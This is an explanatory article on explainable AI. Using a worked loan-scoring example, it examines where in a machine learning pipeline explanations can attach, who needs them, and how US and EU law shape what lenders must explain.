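# Where to place explanations in a machine learning system

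## The parts of a machine learning system and where explanations can attach

A machine learning system is software that derives a rule from past examples and applies it to new cases. A bank might give such a system its records of old loans and use it to estimate how likely a new applicant is to repay. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops ways of telling people why such a system produced a particular output. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that MYCIN, a medical AI system of the 1970s, already had a significant explanation component. Most AI systems of that era worked by explicit logical steps, so a trace of the steps could serve as the explanation, though users often needed more. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, their account of a US military research programme, Gunning and Aha observe that a summary of a system's inner workings is not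 a sufficient explanation. Many models learned from data leave no readable trace, so a designer has to decide what to explain and at which point in the system.

People use "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" for overlapping things, so ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, adopts "explainability" as an umbrella term. It defines explainability as a property of an AI system that enables "a given human audience" to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour. Under this definition, a system can be explainable to its engineers but not to anyone else. An explanation is information given to a person about why a system produced an output or how it generally behaves. Its recipient is the person who has to use it, such as an engineer,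 a loan officer, an applicant or an auditor.

### One loan application, from record to decision

The ordered steps from raw data to human decision form a pipeline, and a small invented lender is enough to show them.

A loan application begins as a raw record. The applicant reports their income and address, and the lender buys a risk score from a credit bureau, a company that collects people's borrowing histories. A higher score means a riskier borrower. At this point a person could ask where each entry came from, whether it is correct, and which borrowers appear in the file of past loans the lender used to build its model.

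The lender then turns the record into features, the columns of numbers that go into the model. It standardises income by subtracting the population average and dividing by the standard deviation. An average income gives z = 0, and this applicant has z = −0.5, half a standard deviation below average. The risk score goes in unchanged, at r = 2 against an average of 1. A formula cannot multiply the word "Harbour", so the lender uses one-hot encoding, which replaces a category with a yes/no column for each possible value. This applicant has a 1 under Harbour and a 0 under Hill and Centre. (Harbour holds 20% of the population, Hill 50% and Centre 30%.) The lender could have encoded the same facts in another format, or feature space. An explanation of the features covers what the columns mean and how the lender converted the facts into them.

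The model is the rule that maps features to an output. This lender's model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features:

log-odds of repayment = 0.2 + 0.8z − 0.5r − 0.3 Harbour + 0.1 Hill + 0 Centre

The odds are the chance of repaying divided by the chance of not repaying, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of repaying, and negative log-odds mean a lower chance. Someone explaining the model would describe its weights. For example, each extra point of risk score lowers the log-odds by 0.5 for every applicant.

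For this applicant the sum is 0.2 − 0.4 − 1.0 − 0.3 = −1.5. The model converts the sum into its output, the probability of repayment, which is 1/(1 + e^1.5) ≈ 18%. The lender approves applications above 50%, so it refuses this one. The lender chose that cut-off, which is not part of the formula, and a lender with a 15% cut-off would have approved the same applicant on the same output.

In larger models such as neural networks, explanations can also attach to activations, the numbers a network computes as it passes its input through many layers of multiplications. The loan formula computes little besides its weighted terms, but a network can have millions of activations, few of which mean anything to a reader until someone works out what they represent. Gunning and Aha describe an early attempt to do this by a team at Raytheon BBN Technologies, which matched individual neurons in an image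 model to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. The system could then use activity in those neurons to explain in a sentence that an object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars.

The last part is the display. A loan officer may see only "18%", "refuse", or a bar chart of reasons, and the applicant may see only a letter. Whoever designs the display decides how much of the earlier explanation reaches them.

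### Molnar's layers and DARPA's boxes

Two diagrams have shaped how people picture this arrangement. One, from the *Methods Overview* chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, has five layers. From bottom to top, they are the world, the data people capture from it, the model that learns from the data, the interpretability methods applied to the model, and the humans who use what those methods produce.

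An interpretable model is simple or structured enough that a person can read its reasoning directly, so the model layer and the interpretability layer merge into one. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, so the two layers stay separate. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* describes this arrangement as two distinct systems, the model and the algorithm that generates explanations of it. The two can disagree, which is why it matters how accurately an explanation describes what the model does (its fidelity). *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) calls explanations from an outside observer "post-hoc rationalisation" and argues that in general nobody can know where they deviate from the system's behaviour without probing case after case.

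Molnar also distinguishes local explanations, which concern one output, from global ones, which concern the model's overall behaviour. The weight of −0.5 on the risk score is a global explanation, while the statement that this applicant's score of 2 lowered the sum by 1.0 is a local one.

The loan formula shows that the merged layer is less simple than it looks, because even a model that a person can read directly needs some calculation before its weights mean much to a customer. Molnar uses logistic regression to make the same point. The weight of 0.8 on income is in log-odds, a unit few people think in. Taking e^0.8 converts it to odds, so one standard deviation more income multiplies the odds of repayment by about 2.2. The effect on the probability depends on the applicant's starting probability. The same increase in income would raise this applicant's probability of repayment from 18%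 to 33%, but would raise a 50% probability to 69%.

The stack leaves out several things that a lender has to settle. It has no layer for features, so the step that turns "Harbour" into a row of zeros and ones is lumped in with the data. It has no place for the 50% cut-off, since the layers run from model to method to human without a decision. It also puts all the humans in one group at the top. The bureau's risk score is hard to place as well, because it enters the lender's data layer but may well be the output of another company's model, with layers of its own that the lender cannot inspect.

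The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, started from the user instead. Its briefing for prospective contractors, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), contains two diagrams. In the first, labelled "Today", a machine learning process turns training data into a learned function, which gives a decision or recommendation to a user with a task. The user is left with questions such as "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?" In the second, labelled "XAI", a new learning process produces an explainable model, and an explanation interface stands between that model and the user, who can now say "I understand why" and "I know when to trust you". The version Gunning and Aha published in 2019 used a picture of a cat. The old system outputs "This is a cat" with a probability of 0.93, and the new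 one adds that the cat has fur, whiskers and claws.

DARPA's diagram improves on the stack in one respect, by giving the interface its own box. This separates the work of making a model readable from the work of making a screen readable, and the programme asked for expertise in both. But the "explainable model" box covers three different approaches that DARPA envisaged: modifying neural networks so that they learn more explainable features, training models with a more readable structure, or experimenting on any existing model from the outside to infer an approximate explainable one. In the third approach, the existing model still makes the decisions, and the user reads about an approximation of it. The diagram doesn't distinguish this approach from the other two.

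The other gap is in the definition of the user. Gunning defined the target as an end user who depends on the system's decisions or recommendations, which fits an intelligence analyst or the loan officer. The refused applicant also depends on the decision, but never operates the system or performs a task with it. A later diagram in Turek's 2021 presentation on the programme, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, partly addressed this by placing developers, end users and regulators along a timeline from conceptual system through prototype and acceptance testing to operation and regulatory review. It still had no separate group for people who are only subject to a decision.

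Neither drawing has much room for choices that people make before training. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) lists six things to explain: the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process, the model's output, the model's quality, and the channel that carries explanations to people. Set-up includes what the model is supposed to predict and how its builders will measure success. For the lender, that means explaining why it predicts repayment rather than, say, whether the applicant could afford a smaller loan. An applicant might reasonably care more about the model's quality, such as how often estimates like their 18% turn out wrong, than about why the estimate was 18%.

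*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which concerns the study of neural networks' internals, argues more generally that people deal with whole systems, so an explanation of the model alone can fall short when other components shape what the system does. Its examples include systems that combine several models or run one inside a loop of further computation. The point also applies to the much simpler loan system, where a bureau's score, a formula and a cut-off together produced the refusal.

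### "Why was this refused?"

An applicant who asks this could get any of the following replies. Each is correct.

| Place in the pipeline | Reply |
|---|---|
| Training data | In past loans, Harbour borrowers repaid less often than Centre borrowers with the same income and risk score. |
| Raw record | The bureau's file on you produced a risk score of 2. |
| Features | Your income is half a standard deviation below average, and your address counts as Harbour. |
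| Model | For every applicant, a higher risk score, a lower income or a Harbour address reduces the estimate. |
| Output | Compared with the average applicant, your risk score lowered your log-odds by 0.5, your income by 0.4 and your district by 0.29. |
| Activations | The formula has only its weighted terms. In a neural network, the reply might name an internal pattern linked to unstable income. |
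| Decision | We approve applications above 50%, and yours came to 18%. |
| Screen | Whatever the lender chose to display, perhaps "high risk score" and nothing else. |

Most published methods explain a system's outputs. Paterakis and colleagues found that most surveys in the field focus on explaining predictions, while only a few deal with data. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* describes explanations of the model itself as "largely forgotten". The amount of research on each kind of explanation is a poor guide to which one a given applicant needs.

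US credit law determines which of these replies a lender must give. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the rule on notices of refusal by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending, requires the reasons to come from the component that the applicant failed. If the application is refused because of the score, the reasons must be factors in the score. If it passes the score but an officer refuses it after reading the file, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even where the score used the same factors. If the score falls in a grey band and the officer refuses the application after reviewing it further, the reasons must come from both. Even an accurate chart of the formula's arithmetic would therefore be the wrong explanation for a refusal that the officer made.

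The rule also applies when a lender buys in a risk score. A separate law may require the lender to disclose the key factors behind a bureau's credit score, but the CFPB states that disclosing them does not satisfy the lender's duty to give its own reasons for refusing an applicant. This duty is fairly limited, since the lender must name the factors but need not describe how or why they counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

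Even within the output row the reply is not fixed, because it depends on a comparison. A feature contribution is the amount by which one input moved an output away from a stated baseline. The table takes the average applicant as its baseline, whose log-odds are 0.2 − 0.5 − 0.06 + 0.05 = −0.31. This applicant is 1.19 lower. Income accounts for 0.8 × (−0.5 − 0) = −0.4 of the gap and the risk score for −0.5 × (2 − 1) = −0.5. The Harbour weight of −0.3, set against an average district effect of −0.01, supplies the remaining −0.29. (For a formula like this one, Molnar notes, the same subtraction yields Shapley values, a widely used way of dividing an output among its inputs.)

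The CFPB accepts that baseline when a lender picks its reasons, or a comparison with applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose those applicants average z = 0.5 and r = 1, with the usual mix of districts. Their log-odds are 0.09, just above the pass mark. Compared with them, this applicant's income contributes −0.8, the risk score still −0.5 and the district still −0.29. The main reason for refusal has changed from risk score to income, although the person, formula and decision are the same. This matters little if the lender lists all three factors, but if it gives only one, that reason reflects the choice of baseline as much as it does the applicant.

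People who receive one of these replies tend to read answers to the other questions into it. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied this with a neural network that scored requests for a higher credit card limit. They interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning and showed them three explanations of one applicant's score. The first gave the contribution of each feature, the second gave the smallest changes that would reach a better score, and the third was a set of curves showing how the score would move as a single feature varied. Participants were asked which features mattered most, whether a given value had helped or hurt, what would happen if it rose, and what the applicant could change to reach a score of 50. No single explanation supported all four answers, yet participants rarely concluded that the information was missing. One participant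 reasoned that because three features had contributed negatively, their values must be low and should go up. In the loan example that inference would be harmful, because the risk score contributed −0.5 and raising it would lower the estimate further.

Putting all three explanations on one dashboard did not reliably help, since participants often kept to a favourite and used the others to confirm it. Xuan and colleagues ran an online study with 316 people, in which "cannot tell from this explanation" was sometimes the right answer. Participants who had seen only feature contributions recognised 28.7% of the unanswerable questions, and those who had seen only the curves recognised 16.4%. Other groups had first used a chatbot that pointed out when a question went beyond the explanation on display, and they recognised 49.7% and 34.3%. A version that also supplied a suitable explanation raised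 the figures to 65.7% and 60.6% in a test taken without the chatbot, so participants still missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions. Accuracy on the answerable questions rose as well, from 67.6% to 80.4% for feature contributions, which would be unlikely if participants had only learned to choose "cannot tell" more often.

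## Deciding who needs the explanation and what they will do with it

In the credit card study by Xuan and colleagues, people who saw an accurate explanation often used it to answer a question it didn't cover. A lender can avoid some of this misuse by working out what each person has to decide before picking an explanation method. If it picks a method first, it will probably end up explaining outputs, because most methods do that.

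### Recipients, actions, questions and deadlines

The lender begins by listing everyone who will need an explanation, including people who never touch the system. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) offers a starting list: developers, operators (such as bankers and doctors), validators (such as auditors) and subjects (such as customers and patients). It sorts people by goals and knowledge more than by job title, since one person can hold several roles. For example, an engineer who checks a colleague's model for unfair treatment is acting as a validator. The paper's table rates subjects low on both technical and domain knowledge, which is probably fair for credit scoring in general. But the applicant knows their own income and address better than anyone at the lender, and may be the only person who can spot a mistake in the record.

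Next, the lender writes down what each recipient can do. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, recommend asking people directly what they would need the model to explain in order to "understand, trust, or contest" a prediction. They also distinguish people who will only read the explanation from people whose reactions will change the model, such as an expert who tells the engineers that a feature is behaving oddly. Once the organisation has settled its goals, it should check those goals with the same people.

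Knowing what the recipient will do with an explanation narrows the question it has to answer. "Why was this loan refused?" has too many correct answers to design for. One test is to write out two possible answers and ask whether the recipient would act differently depending on which was true. Some people only want to know how the lender treated them, which is a good enough reason to explain but gives the designer less guidance.

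Finally, the lender notes the last moment at which an answer would still be useful. For the loan example, the list might look like this:

| Recipient | Possible action | Question | Last useful moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | Approve, refuse or ask for more evidence | Does the 18% rest on a mistake, or leave out something important about this person? | Before the officer decides |
| Applicant | Correct the record, contest the refusal, or change something and reapply | Which facts counted against me, are they right, and would changing them be enough? | While a correction or challenge can still affect the outcome |
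| Engineer | Repair the data, the features or the formula | Does the system compute what we meant it to compute? | Before release, and after that before a fault affects more applicants |
| Auditor | Approve, restrict or stop the use of the model | Does the lender treat comparable applicants alike, and can it show this? | Before approval, or before a later review closes |

Some explanations depend on records that someone has to save long before anyone else asks for them. An auditor may ask next year why the lender refused this applicant, but will get an answer only if somebody saved the inputs, the version of the formula, the cut-off and the officer's notes at the time of the decision.

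One recipient can also need explanations from several places. Suppose the bureau has mixed up two people's files and this applicant's risk score should be 1, not 2. A chart of feature contributions will show that the risk score lowered the log-odds by 0.5, but not that the score is wrong. The applicant needs the raw record to find the mistake. Correcting it raises the log-odds from −1.5 to −1.0 and the estimate from 18% to 27%, so the lender would still refuse. An applicant deciding whether a dispute with the bureau is worth the trouble would want to know that, and working it out requires the model and the cut-off.

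### Whom explanations reached in practice

Three interview studies from 2020 and 2021 describe how organisations handled these choices. For *Who needs to know what, when?* (2021), Dhanorkar, Wolf and colleagues interviewed 30 employees of one large technology and consulting company in August and September 2019. All had worked on AI projects involving text and had explained such a system to someone else.

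The people asking for explanations changed as projects went on. During development, the engineers wanted to know what a model had learned and how to fix it. When the company showed a prototype to a client, the client asked about the training data, regulation, and whether the model would suit its own records. Once a system was in use, people mostly asked when an output surprised them or they needed to know what to do next. At one financial client, the job of looking after a model passed from a specialist in machine learning operations to general IT staff with little experience of AI, so an explanation written for the specialist would no longer have suited its readers.

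Needs also depended on how far the model was from the end user. One model helped to produce a list of influential medical experts for pharmaceutical companies, and clients asked for an explanation when a name they expected was missing. Another classified text for a platform that identified obligations in legal contracts. Its output was used in a later task, so the platform's users would learn only part of what had happened from an explanation of the classification alone. Similarly, in the loan example, explaining how the bureau's model arrived at a risk score of 2 doesn't explain the refusal.

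Dhanorkar and colleagues did not interview clients or end users, so their account of what those people wanted comes from the staff who had to explain things to them. The study is better evidence of how needs vary within projects than of how common each need is.

In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) studied 22 practitioners, 17 of them data scientists or machine learning engineers, at 20 companies. They found three roles. Builders design and test models, and connect them to the organisation's data. Breakers, who include subject experts, product managers and auditors, use other kinds of knowledge to look for faults. Consumers use the results. The work had three stages: planning the model, building and validating it, and putting it into use.

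In finance, explanation began before any model existed. Interviewees brought in business analysts while choosing features, to make sure the features made sense to people who understood lending. In heavily regulated industries, some builders and auditors wrote a document together that explained each feature and why using it would not break the law. During validation, builders examined individual cases, ranked features and compared models. After release, problems often came from outside the model. After a colleague reused old settings, one interviewee struggled to tell whether a fault came from the model or from the software around it.

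The head of AI at a bank told Hong and colleagues that its representatives needed a justification when the bank refused a customer a loan. The representatives also had an interest in granting more loans, so they looked for explanations that would help them turn a refusal into an approval. This can help an applicant whose file still lists a debt they have paid, but it can also lead a representative to coach applicants on what to enter in the form. A designer who assumes that representatives have no stake in the decision will miss these uses of the explanation.

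Bhatt and colleagues looked more directly at who received explanations. They heard from about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools and described what they hoped to get from them. The other 30 or so discussed how their organisations used explanations. Most of those organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the field. Explanations of individual outputs went mostly to engineers, who used them to check models before release. Of the eight deployments in the paper's summary, five served engineers and three served loan officers, risk analysts or content moderators.

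The interviewees gave several reasons for not going further. Explanations often conflicted with what subject experts believed, sometimes because the model had picked up a coincidental pattern, and organisations wanted engineers to find these conflicts before customers did. Some explanations took too long to compute, and others risked exposing private data. One firm supplied explanations for credit models, and risk analysts reviewed these explanations before launch to check whether the model relied on the factors a person would use. Applicants were not yet given the explanations as reasons for an output, but the firm hoped they eventually would be.

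This finding is stronger evidence that explanations rarely reached the people a decision was about than that only engineers received them. Bhatt and colleagues count loan officers as domain experts, although their definition of an end user, anyone who consumes an output or makes a decision based on it, ought to include them. Their sample also leaned towards organisations that had already joined a body concerned with responsible AI, so it may overstate how common explanations were elsewhere.

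Newer work suggests that the gap has not closed. Paterakis and colleagues concluded in 2025 that existing explanation tools remained inaccessible to users without a background in machine learning. They also describe a 2023 study of 36 people who used a tool that builds models automatically. Subject experts preferred a simple approximation of the whole model, while machine learning experts turned to the steps and intermediate results and were the only ones to benefit from explanations of the learning process. This newer work covers tools and proposals more than deployed systems, so it doesn't show who receives explanations in practice today. Legal duties and chatbots could have changed that considerably since 2020.

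### A bank of 112 questions

Designers who don't know what people will ask can borrow from the bank of 112 questions in Holistic Explainable AI, a framework by Paterakis and colleagues. The questions cover all six of the framework's components, from the data to the channel that carries explanations to people. For each question, the bank lists the users who would benefit from an answer and the methods that could supply one.

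The questions are most useful for the parts of a system that designers tend to forget to explain. Those about data cover whether some groups are under-represented and whether missing values follow a pattern. Those about set-up cover why the builders chose a particular measure of success and whether it matches the organisation's goals. One question about model quality is whether the probabilities are accurate for different groups. The lender would need to know this before telling anyone that a prediction of 18% really means an 18% chance.

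The framework divides users into domain experts, data analysts and data scientists according to their skill with data. This helps in choosing vocabulary, but less in working out what someone has the power to do. A loan officer and an auditor might be equally unfamiliar with machine learning but have very different powers. A refused loan applicant doesn't fit any of the three types well, because even a domain expert is supposed to have deep knowledge of the field.

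Some of the assignments are also debatable. Paterakis and colleagues write that error analysis helps domain experts recognise when they shouldn't rely on a model. Yet their summary of the bank case assigns "Where does the model make mistakes?" only to analysts and data scientists, although the loan officer needs the answer at least as much.

When Paterakis and colleagues scored existing software against the question bank, they found low coverage even when they took the best tool in each category for each component. Open-source explanation tools concentrated on outputs, while commercial ones did better on data. The scoring is a little unfair, as they acknowledge, because nobody built an output-explanation tool to answer questions about experimental set-up. Still, it shows that a lender can't expect one package to cover the whole list.

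They propose that a language model should act as the channel, gathering material from the other five components and adapting it to each user. They have not built this system or tested the framework in user studies or surveys, so it is unclear whether people would ask these questions, whether the answers would help them decide anything, and whether the language model would describe the underlying results correctly. The question bank is a good checklist for a lender's first meeting with recipients, but it does not replace that meeting.

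### Criteria for choosing a place

Once the lender knows who needs to do what, it can compare places in the pipeline on seven criteria: the action the recipient can take, the vocabulary they know, the required fidelity, the time available, access to the data and model, legal duty, and the harm of revealing too much.

The action a person can take matters most, because people can rarely use an explanation of something they can't influence. The applicant can act on the raw record, the officer on the output and the decision, and the engineer on the training data, features and model, so their explanations belong at those points. A data scientist in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study said that clients asked whether they could change the feature an explanation pointed to, such as the number of dependents on a loan application, and how knowing about it would help if they couldn't. But a lender that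 mentions only changeable facts will mislead people. This applicant can't easily leave Harbour, yet living there lowered the log-odds by 0.29 compared with the average applicant. Leaving it out would make the explanation less faithful and hide something the applicant might want to contest.

The fidelity an explanation needs depends on what happens if it is wrong. An engineer who gets a bad explanation may rebuild the wrong part of the system, so engineers should work from the recorded features and the model itself, or from activations in a neural network. Post hoc explanations need more caution. One of Hong and colleagues' interviewees used LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case, and got very different results from one run to the next. An officer who wants a rough idea of what to look into can tolerate some error, but nobody can use an explanation that changes when the officer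 reloads the page.

The need for familiar vocabulary, by contrast, favors placing explanations at the raw record and the screen. A product manager told Dhanorkar and colleagues that business users rejected a LIME chart because they found it confusing and its percentages didn't add up to the model's confidence figure. The users asked for a short text summary instead. A team working on medical documents began by showing clients diagrams and equations, then switched to examples within weeks. Better wording on the screen can't always make up for features that mean nothing to the reader. This is one reason to involve subject experts when choosing features, as the finance teams in Hong and colleagues' study did. Familiar wording can still conflict with fidelity, however. "Your risk score was the main problem" is clear, but it is true only relative to a baseline that it doesn't mention.

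Time limits both the computation and the reading. An officer with a queue of applications can take in an output and a few reasons, but not a report on the training data. Computation is trivial for the loan formula and can be very expensive elsewhere. Bhatt and colleagues note that the work of calculating exact Shapley values grows exponentially with the number of features. With three features there are 8 possible combinations to consider, and with 30 there are more than a billion, so most tools approximate and give up some fidelity. An insurer in the same study wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow to be practical. Explanations of the model as a whole avoid this problem because the lender can prepare them in advance, though they can't tell an officer what is unusual about the case on the desk. (When the explanation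 appears can also change the officer's judgement, apart from how long it takes to read.)

Lack of access can rule out some places for an explanation. Dhar and colleagues distinguish methods that need a model's internals, such as its activations, from methods that only need the ability to feed in inputs and observe outputs. The lender can inspect its own formula but not the bureau's, so it can explain how a risk score of 2 affected the estimate, but only the bureau can explain why the score was 2. This often conflicts with the lender's legal duty to give applicants reasons, which applies even when it relies on a model it can't inspect. A lender should therefore negotiate for that information before signing the contract with the supplier.

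The law entitles some recipients to a minimum explanation. Meeting that requirement can favour a placement that serves them poorly by other criteria, so a lender may have to give a more useful explanation alongside the required reasons.

Showing training examples and detailed internals to outsiders risks revealing too much. Three organisations told Bhatt and colleagues that they worried about privacy, because explanations can leak information about a model or its training data. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees, in a project on a workplace forum, noticed that an explanation could identify individual employees. Other interviewees limited what they disclosed to protect their company's technology. Even a modest explanation can reveal more than it seems to. If the applicant learns that a risk score of 2 lowered the log-odds by 0.5 compared with an average score of 1, they can work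 out the exact weight on the risk score. Whether that does any damage depends on how easily the input can be faked. A borrower can't easily fake a bureau's score, but might give a relative's address in Hill.

Secrecy conflicts most with the needs of auditors, who have to see what the lender would rather keep private. The lender can usually resolve this conflict by giving different people different access. A single explanation written for both the public and auditors will probably be unsafe to publish and too incomplete for an audit.

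When the criteria conflict, the lender could start with the legal minimum, then use the action and its deadline to narrow the choice. Access and fidelity will rule out some of the remaining places. Vocabulary, reading time and secrecy then mostly affect how much to show and how to word it. This order is a judgement, and a hospital might reasonably consider privacy much earlier.

### Where the law fixes the place

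Under US law, a lender's reasons for refusing credit must relate to the part of the process that the applicant failed. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A refusal must include specific reasons or tell the applicant of their right to request them. Writing that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score" is not enough. The official commentary does not set a number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help. In effect, the regulation calls for a short explanation of the output or of the officer's review, but not of the training data or formula.

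A reason such as "risk score" gives the applicant little to act on. Another US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, partly makes up for this. When a lender refuses credit because of a credit bureau's report, it must tell the applicant which bureau supplied the report and that they can get a free copy and dispute mistakes in it. Together, the two laws give the applicant reasons for the decision and access to the record behind it.

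The EU's AI Act imposes duties at more points in the pipeline. Annex III lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. A lender that builds its own model is both. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that let deployers interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its output and disregard or override it. The loan officer therefore needs an explanation of the output and enough information about the model's limits to know when not to follow that output.

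The Act also requires technical documentation that regulators can inspect. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended text, the provider must record the system's general logic, the main design choices, what the system optimises for, where the training data came from and how accurate the system is for particular groups. It must also describe the technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs. An auditor therefore gets explanations of the data, set-up and model that no applicant would receive.

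These duties start later than the Act first provided. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the high-risk duties for Annex III uses, which include credit scoring, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in certain products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

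Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, someone subject to a decision based on the output of an Annex III system can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

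The starting date for Article 86 is less clear. The article belongs to a different chapter from the duties on design and instructions, and the guide's list of eleven changes doesn't mention it. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) points out that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 stands, and that the dates move only for certain duties and categories of system. But a right tied to high-risk systems arguably can't apply until the rules for those systems do. A cautious lender would prepare now to answer requests for explanations under Article 86.

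A lender already has to explain some decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Articles 13 to 15, which Bhatt and colleagues quote, entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. This covers decisions made without real human involvement, but having an officer sign each refusal may not exempt the lender. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving the score draws strongly on it.

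The court explained what "meaningful information" requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this. Telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

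If a refusal fell under this ruling, the lender could explain that a risk score of 1 would have raised the estimate to 27%, still too low for approval. With the same score and an income more than 0.75 standard deviations above average, the estimate would have passed 50%. The lender would have to convert both figures into facts the applicant recognises. US law would let it name the risk score and income without explaining how either affected the decision. A lender operating in both places could give everyone the fuller explanation, but it would still need to check that its American notices met US rules.

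### The loan officer, the applicant, the engineer and the auditor

The loan officer has to judge one case in a few minutes, and can ask for a payslip. Their explanation is best placed at the output, beside the raw facts it depends on. The screen might show the 18%, the 50% cut-off and the contributions of income, risk score and district, each next to the original entry and its source. For this formula, the contributions are exact and trivial to compute. The officer also needs to know what the formula leaves out, such as a new job that starts next month, because a human reviewer can take it into account. The weights would take up space without helping, and could show an officer who wants to approve more loans which entries to adjust.

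The applicant should get the reasons for the decision first, then a way to check the record behind them. The reasons should include the district, because the applicant may want to challenge its use even if they can't do much about it. They don't need the log-odds or the training data, which contains other people's histories. If the officer refused the loan for their own reasons, the applicant needs those instead.

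Engineers need the most detail and the least translation, and the lender has little reason to keep its formula from them. Their explanations should begin at the features, because faults there can be invisible at later stages. If a software error leaves all three district columns at 0, this applicant's log-odds become −1.2 instead of −1.5, and the estimate rises from 18% to 23%. The contribution chart then shows a district effect of +0.01, which looks ordinary. Comparing the word "Harbour" in the raw record with the three zeros reveals the error at once.

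The auditor has to look across applicants, so the weights are a better place to start than explanations of single outputs. Harbour has a weight of −0.3 and Hill has +0.1, a gap of 0.4. Dividing that by the income weight of 0.8 gives 0.5, so a Harbour resident needs an income half a standard deviation higher than a Hill resident with the same risk score to get the same estimate. The auditor can then ask whether the loan records justify that gap, whether the district is a proxy for something the law forbids the lender to use, and how often officers overrule the formula for people from each district. To answer those questions, the auditor will need permission to see the model, the training data and the decision log.

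## Explaining the training data

An auditor who wants to know whether the lender treats Harbour residents fairly will eventually ask about the loans used to fit the formula. Much of the answer is available before anyone fits a model. An explanation of an output can't provide that answer because the explanation takes the training records as given. The chart of contributions would show −0.29 for this applicant's district whether the lender had based that figure on fifty or fifty thousand Harbour loans.

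### People missing from the loan file

Suppose the lender has 10,000 past applications. It approved 6,000 of them and knows which of those borrowers repaid. It doesn't know whether the other 4,000 applicants would have repaid, so it can't use their applications to train the formula.

| District | Applications | Approved, repayment known | Refused, repayment unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 2,000 | 600 | 1,400 |
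| Hill | 5,000 | 3,600 | 1,400 |
| Centre | 3,000 | 1,800 | 1,200 |

Harbour accounts for 20% of the applications but only 10% of the repayment records. A bigger problem than the small number of records is that officers presumably chose these 600 borrowers because they looked safer than the 1,400 applicants they refused. The lender then applies the formula to every applicant.

There are far fewer repayment records for people like this applicant. Suppose 200 earlier applicants from Harbour had a similar income and a risk score of 2. Officers approved 20 of them, and 4 repaid. That is 20%, close to the formula's 18%, but the match doesn't show that the estimate is sound, because nobody knows how many of the 180 refused applicants would have repaid. The true rate for the group could be anywhere from 2% (4 in 200), if none of them would have, to 92% (184 in 200), if all of them would have. Neither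 extreme is likely, and a lender would usually assume that the refused applicants were somewhat worse risks, but nothing in the file can confirm this. To find out, the lender would have to approve a random sample of people it would normally refuse and wait to see who repaid.

The gap can also widen if the lender retrains only on loans that the current formula approves, because the next file will then contain almost nobody like this applicant.

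### Preparing an account of the data

A widely used starting point is the datasheet, a format that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. It documents a dataset's motivation, creation, composition, intended uses, distribution and maintenance. Anik (2020), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, a master's thesis at the University of Manitoba, notes that its main readers were meant to be the people who build machine learning systems. For the loan file, the work might go like this:

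1. Trace every column to its source and date.
2. Count who drops out between the population the model will serve and the final file. Besides refused applicants, this includes borrowers whose loans are too recent to have an outcome and people whose records staff deleted because an entry was missing.
3. Write down how staff decided on each label. "Repaid" sounds like a plain fact, but if the lender counts any payment more than 90 days late as a failure, someone who paid late and cleared the debt gets the same label as someone who never paid. A second person should relabel a sample to see how often the two disagree.
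4. Check which columns stand in for others, including facts the lender doesn't collect.
5. List the known errors and the uses the data is unfit for, and save the list with that version of the file.

The fourth step usually needs outside data. Suppose a census shows that 60% of Harbour residents belong to an ethnic minority that makes up 20% of the city. Harbour holds 20% of the city's population, so its minority residents are 12% of the city, or 60% of the minority. Its other residents are 8% of the city, or 10% of everyone outside the minority. The Harbour weight of −0.3 therefore applies to 60% of the minority and 10% of everyone else, although no column records ethnicity.

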